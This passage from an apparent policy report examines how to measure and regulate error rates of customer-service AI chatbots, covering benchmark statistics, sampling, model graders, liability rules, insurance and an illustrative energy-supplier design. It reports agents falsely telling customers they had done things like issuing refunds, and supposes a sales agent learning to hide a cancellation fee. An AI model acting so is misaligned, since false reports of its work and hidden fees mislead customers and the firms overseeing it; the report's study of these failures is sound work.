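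The failure rate in these tests does not measure how often an agent breaches the law, because the tasks are harder than most customers' questions and an agent can fail one without misleading anybody. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) classified the 1,730 failures among 9,876 test conversations involving eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 753 failures, the agent admitted it could not finish, passed the customer to staff or was still asking for confirmation. In 616, it told the customer it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. The other 361 were unclear. The 616 false claims would matter far more under a conduct regime than the 753 failures in the first group.

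The tests can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks, because the right response to many of them is to leave the database unchanged. Yano and colleagues found that the scoring program treated empty replies as technical faults and left them out of the results. When they counted these replies as failures, one small model's airline score fell from 93.3 to 28.7 per cent. They also judged about 10 per cent of the original airline and retail tasks invalid, for example because the customer's instructions did not say which of several cards to use.

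### Average success and repeated success

Sierra's tests also measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If the agent has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding on all k attempts is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all the tasks. When k is more than 1, pass^k is lower than the average success rate unless p is exactly 0 or 1 for every task.

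The gap between an agent's success rate on one attempt and on four in a row depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task will complete only 66 per cent of them four times in a row, but one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth will score 90 per cent on both measures. GPT-5.5's failures on the banking tasks clustered by task, as GPT-5.4's did in the airline tests. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 completed 20.6 per cent of the banking tasks on all four attempts, when the same average success rate spread evenly across tasks would have given only 2 per cent.

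Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by averaging (2p − 1)^2 over the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The score is 1 if every task always turns out the same way and 0 if the agent completes every task half the time. A task that the agent completes in four runs out of five contributes 0.36. On *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the team's Princeton leaderboard for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, the top agent succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time and had a consistency score of 0.77.

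A customer who asks a question once faces the average error rate, so that is the figure to use for predicting contraventions. Testing whether the agent succeeds every time it gets the same request is more useful for deciding what to delegate. If the agent always fails at one in ten kinds of request, the firm can send those kinds to staff, but if it fails at random on a tenth of every kind, the firm can't tell in advance which requests to send.

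### How often staff get it wrong

Little published evidence shows how often staff make similar errors. TIGTA (2026), the watchdog for the US tax agency (IRS), listened to 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls that the IRS recorded on two groups of telephone lines over three months in 2025. Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that 52 of the callers, or 26 per cent, did not get quality service. With a sample of 200, the true share could be between about 20 and 32 per cent. These figures include unclear and incomplete help as well as wrong answers, so staff probably misled a smaller share of callers.

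In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard queries, while the others answered every chat themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that the agent shortened chats and made little difference to how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days. But customers rated the standard chats much lower when the agent handled them. The experiment did not measure how often the agent or the workers gave wrong answers, and the agent is more than two years old. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of staff and a late-2026 model on the same customers' questions.

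### How many conversations to read

Public tests are too small to show that an error rate is as low as 0.1 per cent. An agent that passed all 97 tasks in a banking test could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. To show a lower rate, a firm has to read a larger random sample of its own customer conversations.

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a year without contraventions. The highest plausible rate at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small rates, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no errors in 3,000 conversations is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 errors in a million conversations. The limit rises to about 0.16 per cent if the sample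 contains one error and about 0.26 per cent if it contains three.

An error-free sample of 3,000 is also hard to achieve. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent will produce such a sample only 5 per cent of the time. Even a chatbot with a true rate of 0.02 per cent will make at least one error in 45 per cent of samples that size.

Telling an error rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent takes a much larger sample. In 3,000 conversations a firm would expect three errors at the lower rate and six at the higher, and chance could easily produce four or five in either case. In 15,700 conversations it would expect about 16 or 31. If the firm treats 22 errors or fewer as evidence of the lower rate and 23 or more as evidence of the higher, it has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, whichever rate is the true one. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each conversation would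 need about five months to read them all.

To compare two versions of a chatbot, the firm has to read even more conversations, because it knows neither version's error rate in advance. To tell a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent with the same confidence, it would need about 32,000 conversations from each version.

### Grading by a second model

Most firms will not pay people to read that many conversations, so they use a second language model to grade them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it marks as good.

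If a grader catches 90 per cent of errors, clears 98 per cent of good answers and flags 3 per cent of all conversations, the true error rate is not 3 per cent. The flagged conversations include both real errors and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model graders:

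true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 3 per cent of conversations, and it correctly flags 90 per cent of those with an error and correctly passes 98 per cent of those without one. The true error rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1 per cent. In 100,000 conversations, 1,136 would contain an error. The grader would flag 1,023 of them and miss 113. It would also flag 1,977 good conversations, so about two-thirds of its 3,000 flags would be false.

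The result depends heavily on the specificity, the share of good answers that the grader clears. If that share were 97.5 per cent instead of 98, the same flagged share would mean a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent, half as high. To measure specificity, people have to grade a calibration sample of conversations themselves and compare the grader's verdicts with their own. If the grader clears 980 of 1,000 good answers in the sample, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.1 to 98.9 per cent, and the error rate from about 0.15 to 2.1 per cent.

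When errors are rare, the formula can give a negative rate. A grader with a specificity of 98 per cent flags about 2 per cent of conversations even if none contains an error, so if the grader flags fewer than that, the estimate falls below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a model that cleared 96.8 per cent of negative cases, and avoided negative estimates by setting them to zero whenever the flagged share fell below 3.2 per cent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1 per cent of items are violations, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of acceptable items will produce about as many false alarms as real detections.

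According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the grader is so weak that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If a grader caught 60 per cent of errors and cleared 50 per cent of good answers, the formula would divide by 0.1, so an uncertainty of one percentage point in the flagged share would become ten points in the estimated error rate.

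### How accurate graders are

Studies often report how frequently a grader agrees with people. In *SlackBench* (2026), a November test of agents on workplace projects, the model grader matched human reviewers on 95.8 per cent of 264 verdicts. That is a good result, but agreement is a poor measure of whether a grader catches rare errors. If 1 per cent of conversations contain an error, a grader that passes every conversation agrees with people 99 per cent of the time but catches no errors.

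Advani tested whether five models could distinguish a customer-service agent's false claims of success from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to rate a conversation as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple statistical program based on which words appeared in the conversation scored 0.83. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

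*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic check that decided whether the agent passed flagged none of them. The model grader had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the basket or the step where the customer confirms the order. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use the form.

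A firm could make the same mistake by asking its grader only whether an answer was helpful and polite. The form needs a heading for each kind of error the firm wants to count, and someone has to act on the results. The correction formula would not have helped the coffee brand, because a flagged share of zero contains no information about the errors the check missed.

A firm may not need a grader to detect wrong actions. If the chatbot tells a customer that it has refunded $686, an ordinary program can check the ledger for the refund.

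### What breaks an estimate

A firm that counts the wrong thing or samples the wrong conversations can get the wrong error rate, even with a large sample and an accurate grader.

**Several errors in one conversation.** Among 10,000 conversations with eight answers each, 30 might contain one error and 20 might contain three. That is 50 bad conversations (0.5 per cent) and 90 bad answers (0.11 per cent). A regulator that counts each false statement would start from 90, and one that counts customers would start from 50. Errors in the same conversation are not independent, because a chatbot that gets a fee wrong in one answer is likely to repeat the mistake in the next. A firm that treats the 80,000 answers as independent observations will therefore overestimate the precision of its error rate.

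A model's performance with typical customers can be a poor guide to its performance with others. Yano and colleagues ran the same 114 telecoms tasks in English and Japanese. The open model gpt-oss-120b completed 92.7 per cent in English and 64.6 per cent in Japanese, while GLM-5.2 completed 98.2 per cent in both. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are still sensitive to rewording, so a customer who asks to "end my plan" may get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription".

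**Test questions may differ from live ones.** Simulated customers are cheap and rarely make errors serious enough to make a task impossible. Shi and colleagues found such errors in only four of the 194 banking conversations they checked. But they acknowledge that their simulated customers lack the variety of real ones, who differ in expertise, use slang and write unclear messages. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that people and models behaved differently when given the same 165 customer roles. OpenRouter also notes that changing the model that plays the customer shifts every agent's score.

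The same problem can affect the grader. Its sensitivity on simple questions about opening hours may not hold for questions about pensions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample makes the correction more precise, but the correction still assumes that the sample resembles the conversations the firm wants to measure.

Complaints are a poor substitute for checking a sample of conversations, because a customer who is told that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive. In Advani's airline and retail conversations, 45 and 47 per cent of failures ended with a false claim of success, compared with 3 per cent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. Ratings are also incomplete, since customers rated only 17 per cent of the chats in the Alibaba experiment.

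An estimated error rate applies to the version of the chatbot that produced the conversations. If a chatbot misleads 0.1 per cent of customers for 85 days, and an update then raises the rate to 1 per cent for five days, the average over the 90 days is only 0.15 per cent. The rate can change even when the firm changes nothing, because the supplier may update the model or run it differently. OpenRouter finds that the same model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. A correct answer can also become wrong when a tariff or database changes.

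### Stratified samples and fresh tests

Stratified sampling deals with some of these problems. The firm divides its conversations into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all conversations.

A firm can measure the error rate for a small group of customers more precisely by sampling more of their conversations. If customers with limited English account for 5 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of theirs. Finding no errors in those 150 would put an upper limit of 2 per cent on the group's error rate. If the firm instead reads 1,500 conversations from that group and 1,500 from everyone else, finding no errors in the group's conversations would lower the limit to 0.2 per cent.

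The firm needs to weight each group's error rate by its share of all conversations. Suppose it finds 15 errors in the 1,500 conversations sampled from the small group and one in the 1,500 sampled from the rest. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 0.53 per cent. But the small group, with its error rate of 1 per cent, makes up only a twentieth of all conversations, so the weighted estimate is about 0.11 per cent.

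Stratified sampling also makes an imperfect grader more useful. In the example of 100,000 conversations, staff could read all 3,000 that the grader flagged, which would show exactly how many of the flags were right. They could then read 3,000 of the 97,000 that it cleared, to estimate how many errors it missed. The estimated total would have a margin of error of about 120 errors, compared with about 270 if staff read 6,000 conversations at random. The firm would also find about 90 per cent of the affected customers, instead of 6 per cent, and would not need to know the grader's accuracy in advance.

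A firm needs to retest the system whenever it makes a change, much as Ofcom required call centres to retest their answering machine detection whenever they changed its settings. Before releasing an update, the firm can test the new version on a fixed set of questions that includes past mistakes. This should catch many shared errors, such as a wrong fee, but it gives little information about the overall error rate. If staff keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes the same questions, a pass eventually shows only that it can answer those questions, so they need to add new ones regularly.

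After updating the model, the firm has to restart its count with new conversations. It should also recheck the grader, because the earlier estimates of its sensitivity and specificity apply only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new model's answers.

A small sample will usually catch a large rise in the error rate. A firm could read 300 random conversations on the first day after an update and investigate if it found two or more errors. If the update had raised the error rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the firm would find at least two about 80 per cent of the time. If the rate was still 0.1 per cent, it would raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. This check would usually miss a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which would take weeks of further sampling to detect.

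## What the cases share, where they differ and what would suit language models

Once a firm can measure its chatbot's error rate, a regulator can attach consequences to that rate. The table compares how regulators and legislators treated earlier machines and processes, including cases where they refused to set a limit.

| Case | What counts, and the limit | Who set it | Measurement | Who bears the individual loss | Above the limit | Has it lasted? |
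|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned calls, US | Answered calls with no agent: 3 per cent per campaign over 30 days | FTC, in a rule | Firm's dialler records | Person called | Firm loses its protection for every abandoned call | Yes, since 2003 |
| Abandoned calls, Britain | The same, over 24 hours | Ofcom, in an enforcement policy | Dialler records, plus an estimate of silent calls from 2008 | Person called | Greater risk of a fine | No, Ofcom dropped it in 2016 |
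| Online card payments, EU | Stolen money as a share of payments: 0.01 to 0.13 per cent | European Commission, in a regulation | Bank's records, with a yearly audit | Bank, by law | Bank must authenticate more payments | Yes, since 2019, though the figures may change |
| Mortgage finance charge, US | Understatement on one loan: $100 | Congress, in a statute | Recalculation of the loan | Borrower, up to the limit | Lender may owe damages | Yes, since 1995 |
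| Lending registers, US | Wrong entries in a sample: three or four in one field fail | FFIEC, in guidelines for examiners | Examiners' random sample | People who rely on the data | Lender corrects the whole field | Yes, since 2017 |
| Electricity meters, Britain | Average size and spread of errors in a sample | OPSS, in a handbook | Laboratory tests | Household, unless a test shows its own meter is wrong | Suppliers replace the type | Yes |
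| Phone bills, Britain | Billing errors, up to a maximum rate | Ofcom, in a Direction | Approved auditors | Provider, which must correct each overcharge | Provider fails the standard | Apparently yes |
| Breach reports, Australia | Customers harmed by one cause: ten people, A$1,000 in total | ASIC, in an exemption | Firm's own investigation | Firm, which must put the breach right | Firm must report it | Yes, wider since 2025 |
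| Missed energy appointments, Britain | Each failure, no limit | Ofgem, in a rule | Supplier's records | Supplier, which pays £40 | No limit: supplier pays every time | Yes, wider since 2026 |
| Blocked calls, US | Wrongly blocked calls, no limit | FCC, on Congress's instruction | No set method | Caller and customer | No limit: the filter must be reasonable | Yes, since 2020 |
| Misleading statements, EU | Each statement, no limit | EU legislators, and a court that refused to add a threshold | Complaints and investigations | Customer, unless he or she claims | No limit: one is a breach | Yes, since 2005 |
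| Payment plans in Australia, fraud claims in the US | Each decision without the required consideration, no limit | Legislators and regulators | Firm's records | Customer, until the firm compensates | No limit: every one is a breach | Yes, the duties remain |
| Consumer Duty, Britain | Poor outcomes for customers, no limit | FCA, in a rule | Measures that the firm chooses | Firm, if it caused foreseeable harm | No limit: the FCA judges the firm's conduct | Yes, since 2023 |

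### Patterns and exceptions

Only three of the eight arrangements with a numerical tolerance for error guarantee compensation for the people harmed: card payments, phone bills and the Australian exemption. Households can recover the cost of an inaccurate meter only if somebody tests it, and nobody pays the recipients of abandoned calls. Guaranteed compensation is more common among the arrangements for errors that take a definite sum from a particular person. A lender that leaves a courier fee out of the finance charge misstates the price, but does not necessarily charge the borrower more. A chatbot that misstates an exit fee usually costs the customer a definite sum, so the card rules are a better precedent for it than the rules on abandoned calls.

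A number in a rule has also been safer for firms than a number in an enforcement policy. The FTC's limit has lasted 23 years and the mortgage tolerance 31, while Ofcom disowned its figure after ten. Ofcom's figure is only one failure, and the guidelines for lending registers have survived without being a rule. But those guidelines determine only whether a lender must correct its data, so no lender could mistake them for permission to break the law. A rule does not make a number permanent, since the FCA removed its contactless limits by changing its own rules, but it does ensure that a firm which relied on the number at the time has a defence.

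Limits also seem to work better where somebody can detect the error and has a reason to record it, as a cardholder does with a stolen payment. The British limit on abandoned calls was much less reliable while call centres left silent calls out of their rates. Customers often do not notice a chatbot's wrong answer, which makes a limit less likely to work, but the firm has a transcript that a reviewer can check.

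None of these arrangements makes it lawful for a set share of statements to customers to be false. The mortgage tolerance comes closest, but it limits the size of each error, not the number of errors. A rule that let a chatbot mislead one customer in 1,000 without a breach would therefore have no precedent among them.

### Strict liability or reasonable care

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A single operator, which controls the system and profits from its use, would compensate anyone the system harmed, so victims would not have to work out whether the developer, supplier or user had caused the fault. The operator could cover the cost through insurance and prices, and share it with other firms in the supply chain. Bertolini ranks a fault-based rule second. The European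 Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

Most customer-service chatbots are not high-risk systems under the EU's definition, so Bertolini's rule would not cover a wrong answer about a refund. But the same principle already applies to some of the cases in the table. A bank must refund a stolen payment, and an energy supplier must pay £40 for a missed appointment, however careful they were.

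In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that a firm should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program. If the law would hold a human adviser to the highest standard of care, it should hold the firm to that standard when software gives the advice. If the law imposes strict liability for an employee's mistake, it should do the same for a program's.

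Ayres and Balkin's proposal would make the most difference where liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. They think today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a firm might escape such rules by using one. They would instead ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care to reduce the risk. The usual reason for requiring proof of intention is to protect human freedom, especially the freedom to speak without fear of liability for an honest mistake, and a program has no such freedom. They would also treat a language model that invents a defamatory claim as a badly designed product. Its designers would have to test it, filter its output and keep it up to date, and a warning to users would not excuse poor design.

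*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disagrees with Ayres and Balkin about intention. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person. Suppose a sales agent learns to hide a cancellation fee because customers then buy more. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether the firm was careless in training and supervising the agent. Under Gervais and Nay's, it might find that the agent hid the fee on purpose, which could matter where a penalty or a defence depends on intention.

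Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) compares strict liability with negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless. In one example, an extra hour of checking costs a developer $100 and cuts the chance of a $20,000 harm from 10 to 9 per cent. Under negligence, the developer's expected cost is $100 with the extra check and $2,000 without it. Under strict liability, it is $1,900 with the check and $2,000 without it, so checking is cheaper under either rule.

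To set a good standard of care for negligence, a legislator or court has to know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents, whereas under strict liability the firm can weigh these itself. Sarel adds that courts learn how firms behave from negligence cases, because judges have to examine the precautions. Strict liability also gives firms more reason to consider how much they use a risky system, since every extra conversation adds to the expected damages. A firm with a chatbot knows far more about its errors than a regulator does, which favours strict liability for redress. The case for it is weaker for fines, because a firm that pays for every harm and is fined as well may spend more on precautions than they are worth.

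### Safe harbours tied to testing

Others want to protect firms that submit their systems to testing. The non-profit Fathom campaigned for state laws that would let AI developers volunteer their systems for testing by outside panels and give certified firms some legal protection (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. The law firm Pillsbury describes an early version in which certification gave developers a defence to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, unless they had misbehaved intentionally. Another version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

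The bill became law in September 2026 without these protections, judging by the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It requires California's Government Operations Agency to take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. The original bill would also have done little for a shop with a faulty chatbot, because it protected developers, and only in cases of injury or property damage.

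US Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability for their products' errors, according to the text on congress.wiki. It defines a model card as a public document that sets out how the developer evaluated the product, how well it performed and what its limitations are. The bill also defines "learned professional" and "client", so it seems aimed at tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers rather than public chatbots.

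Testing before launch is a weak basis for lasting protection from liability, since a firm can change a chatbot's instructions the next day. The American safe harbour for call blocking avoids this problem because protection depends on how the firm runs its filter and corrects mistakes day to day.

### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set their own limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Before launch, the provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

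The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and that the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article contains a number. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which may eventually produce common figures. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using the older principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that interpretation, a provider with a low error rate would still have to make any further improvement that was cheap enough.

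A declared figure could be useful even if the provider chose it. If a lender buys a credit-assessment tool with a declared accuracy of 97 per cent but measures 93 per cent on its own applicants, it can complain to the provider with evidence. If the lender keeps using the tool, a regulator can ask why.

These rules do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated reasons were that technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Customer-service chatbots will usually fall outside the rules anyway. Under the same regulation, a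 system intended only to assist users has no safety function, so an energy supplier's help chatbot would not become high-risk as a safety component.

### Insurance against a falling success rate

Insurers have already put numbers on acceptable performance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal fees and damages when an AI tool harms a customer or another third party. A single mistake does not trigger the policy, but it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, according to the *Financial Times* article *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected, so the loss would not have been covered if the chatbot had always been that unreliable.

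Mosaic and the reinsurer Munich Re offer up to €15 million of cover if a system misses an accuracy target that the provider has guaranteed to its customer. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a fraud detector that must catch at least 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions. The insurer sets the threshold separately for each risk. To do so, it needs past data that compares the system's predictions with what happened, and few firms have such data for chatbot answers.

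In another example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and the policy pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This human benchmark puts something close to Ayres and Balkin's principle into a contract.

Performance insurance covers only errors above the agreed rate. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a year and the agreed accuracy is 95 per cent, the firm has to pay for the first 50,000 wrong answers itself. Insurance also affects only who finally bears the loss, so a misled customer still has to claim compensation from the firm, and the firm has still broken the law.

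Firms may find cover harder to get. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from some general commercial liability policies. More than 90 per cent of businesses in a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, thought they needed cover for AI. The results also suggested adverse selection, in which the riskiest firms are the keenest to buy. Sarel worries that firms may take less care once insured and later pretend that they took precautions. An insurer that monitors the error rate, as Mosaic's policies require, can limit both problems.

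### A trial design for an energy supplier

None of these proposals would find and repay every customer a chatbot misleads, but a combined design might do better. Suppose a British energy supplier's AI tool holds a million conversations a year, or 250,000 a quarter. All figures in this example are invented.

Each quarter, reviewers read 9,000 randomly chosen conversations and sort the errors by severity.

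| Severity | Limit, as a share of conversations | Errors that suspend the tool | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: lost time | 0.5 per cent | 57 in the sample | A corrected answer |
| Serious: lost money or a lost right that the supplier can restore | 0.1 per cent | 15 in the sample | The loss, plus £40 |
| Severe: harm that a refund cannot undo | None allowed | 1, however the supplier learns of it | Individually assessed compensation |

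At the limit of 0.1 per cent, reviewers would expect nine serious errors in the sample. The design sets the trigger at 15 because chance alone could produce ten or 12. A tool at the limit has a 4 per cent chance of suspension in any quarter. A tool at twice the limit has a 79 per cent chance, and one at half the limit has almost no chance. Sampling is too slow for severe errors, and the best protection against them is to give the tool no power to disconnect anyone.

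The sample shows how often the tool errs, but it includes fewer than 4 per cent of the harmed customers. To find the rest, a second model reads all one million conversations. Suppose 500 contain a serious error, and the model flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Staff then read about 20,400 flagged conversations and find 450 harmed customers. If each has lost £60, the supplier pays them £45,000. At three minutes a conversation and £30 an hour, reading the flagged conversations costs about £31,000 a year and reading the random samples £54,000. The total is £130,000, or 13p a conversation, plus the cost of running the second model. About 50 harmed customers are still found only by chance or if they complain.

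Errors that share a cause need faster treatment. If somebody loads an old price list and the tool quotes the wrong exit fee to 3,000 customers in two days, the supplier must tell Ofgem as soon as it traces ten of the errors to the same cause, which is the number ASIC uses. It then corrects the list and contacts and pays everyone affected. At £100 each, that costs £300,000, more than six times the yearly bill for scattered errors, so the supplier has a strong reason to check price lists before loading them.

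Those 3,000 errors are 1.2 per cent of the quarter's conversations, 12 times the limit. Suspending the tool after the list is corrected would protect nobody. The design therefore leaves errors with a shared cause out of the quarterly count if the supplier can name the cause, show that it is fixed, and list the customers it paid. Without those conditions, a supplier could avoid suspension by describing its scattered errors as one fault.

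A suspension can be limited to the topic that causes most of the errors. If that topic is exit fees, the tool still drafts answers about them, but staff check each one before the customer sees it. The drafts also provide a new sample. Three serious errors in 9,000 drafts is the most that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tool's rate is below 0.1 per cent. This is much stricter than the test for staying in service. A tool with a true rate of 0.05 per cent would pass only about one time in three, and one with a rate of 0.02 per cent about nine times in ten. A supplier would therefore want to keep its error rate well below the limit.

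### Objections to the design

Sarel warns that if compliance with a standard exempts firms from liability, they have an incentive to "only just comply". Telemarketers had the same incentive once the FTC let them average their abandoned calls over 30 days. In this design, the supplier pays for the errors it finds even when its error rate is below the limit. If it let its serious error rate double from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, it would owe another £45,000 a year and run a 16 per cent risk of suspension during the year. It would therefore keep a control that prevented the increase for £30,000 a year, but might drop one that cost £200,000. An economist might accept that, provided that the fixed payment of £100 covers the harm to each customer. If it does not, the regulator can raise the payment or lower the limit.

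Averages can still hide errors that fall on vulnerable people. Suppose one conversation in 20 is with a customer the supplier has registered as vulnerable, and the tool makes serious errors in 0.8 per cent of those conversations and 0.05 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is under 0.09 per cent, so the tool would usually pass. Separately sampling 1,500 conversations with registered customers each quarter, and suspending the tool at five serious errors, would catch this problem 99 per cent of the time and cost another £9,000 a year. It would not help vulnerable people the supplier has not identified, who may need help most.

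The supplier also reviews its own conversations, and it has a financial reason to be lenient because it pays nothing for errors its reviewers overlook. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because the provider chooses its own thresholds. If Ofgem reread 300 of the 9,000 sampled conversations, it would probably miss a cover-up. If the sample contained four concealed errors, Ofgem would find at least one only about 13 per cent of the time. It would learn more by secretly adding 50 conversations with known errors to those the supplier reviews. If the reviewers caught only 35, their true detection rate would probably be between about 56 and 81 per cent, and Ofgem could correct the supplier's figures or order it to use outside reviewers. Verification organisations like those in the California law could do this work, provided that the supplier did not choose which transcripts they saw.

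Ofgem may lack the power to do all of this. It could probably write sampling, payments and suspension into suppliers' licences, whose conditions it already enforces. But, like Ofcom, it could not legalise conduct that Parliament has banned, so a supplier that stayed within every limit could still have committed hundreds of breaches. The limits would determine only whether the tool could keep running. Ofgem would have to make this clear, or suppliers would misread them, just as call centres misread Ofcom's three per cent limit.

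Firms would gain more if Parliament copied the American tolerance cure. A misleading answer would then stop being a breach once the firm had found the customer and repaid the loss in full within, say, 60 days. Customers would keep their remedy, but a dishonest firm could mislead them deliberately and repay only those it expected a regulator to find. Parliament would have to exclude deliberate deception, so it might need something like Gervais and Nay's test to decide when a sales agent's deception was deliberate.

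The design could also deprive customers of a tool that makes fewer serious errors than the supplier's staff. A tool that makes serious errors in 0.2 per cent of conversations will probably be suspended. If staff make them in 0.4 per cent, moving all 250,000 of a quarter's conversations to staff would raise the number of misled customers from 500 to 1,000, and many customers would wait longer for an answer. The supplier should be able to keep using a tool that exceeds the limit if it shows that its staff do worse on the same subjects. This would require reviewers to mark staff and AI conversations without knowing which was which, at an extra cost of about £54,000 a year.

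This exception goes further than Ayres and Balkin, who argue that a program should not be held to a lower standard than a person. It could also let a firm's tool make as many mistakes as badly trained staff. Ofgem could prevent that by comparing the tool with staff at the better suppliers. The human error rate of 0.4 per cent is invented, like the other figures, and suppliers would have to start sampling their own staff's conversations to find the real one.
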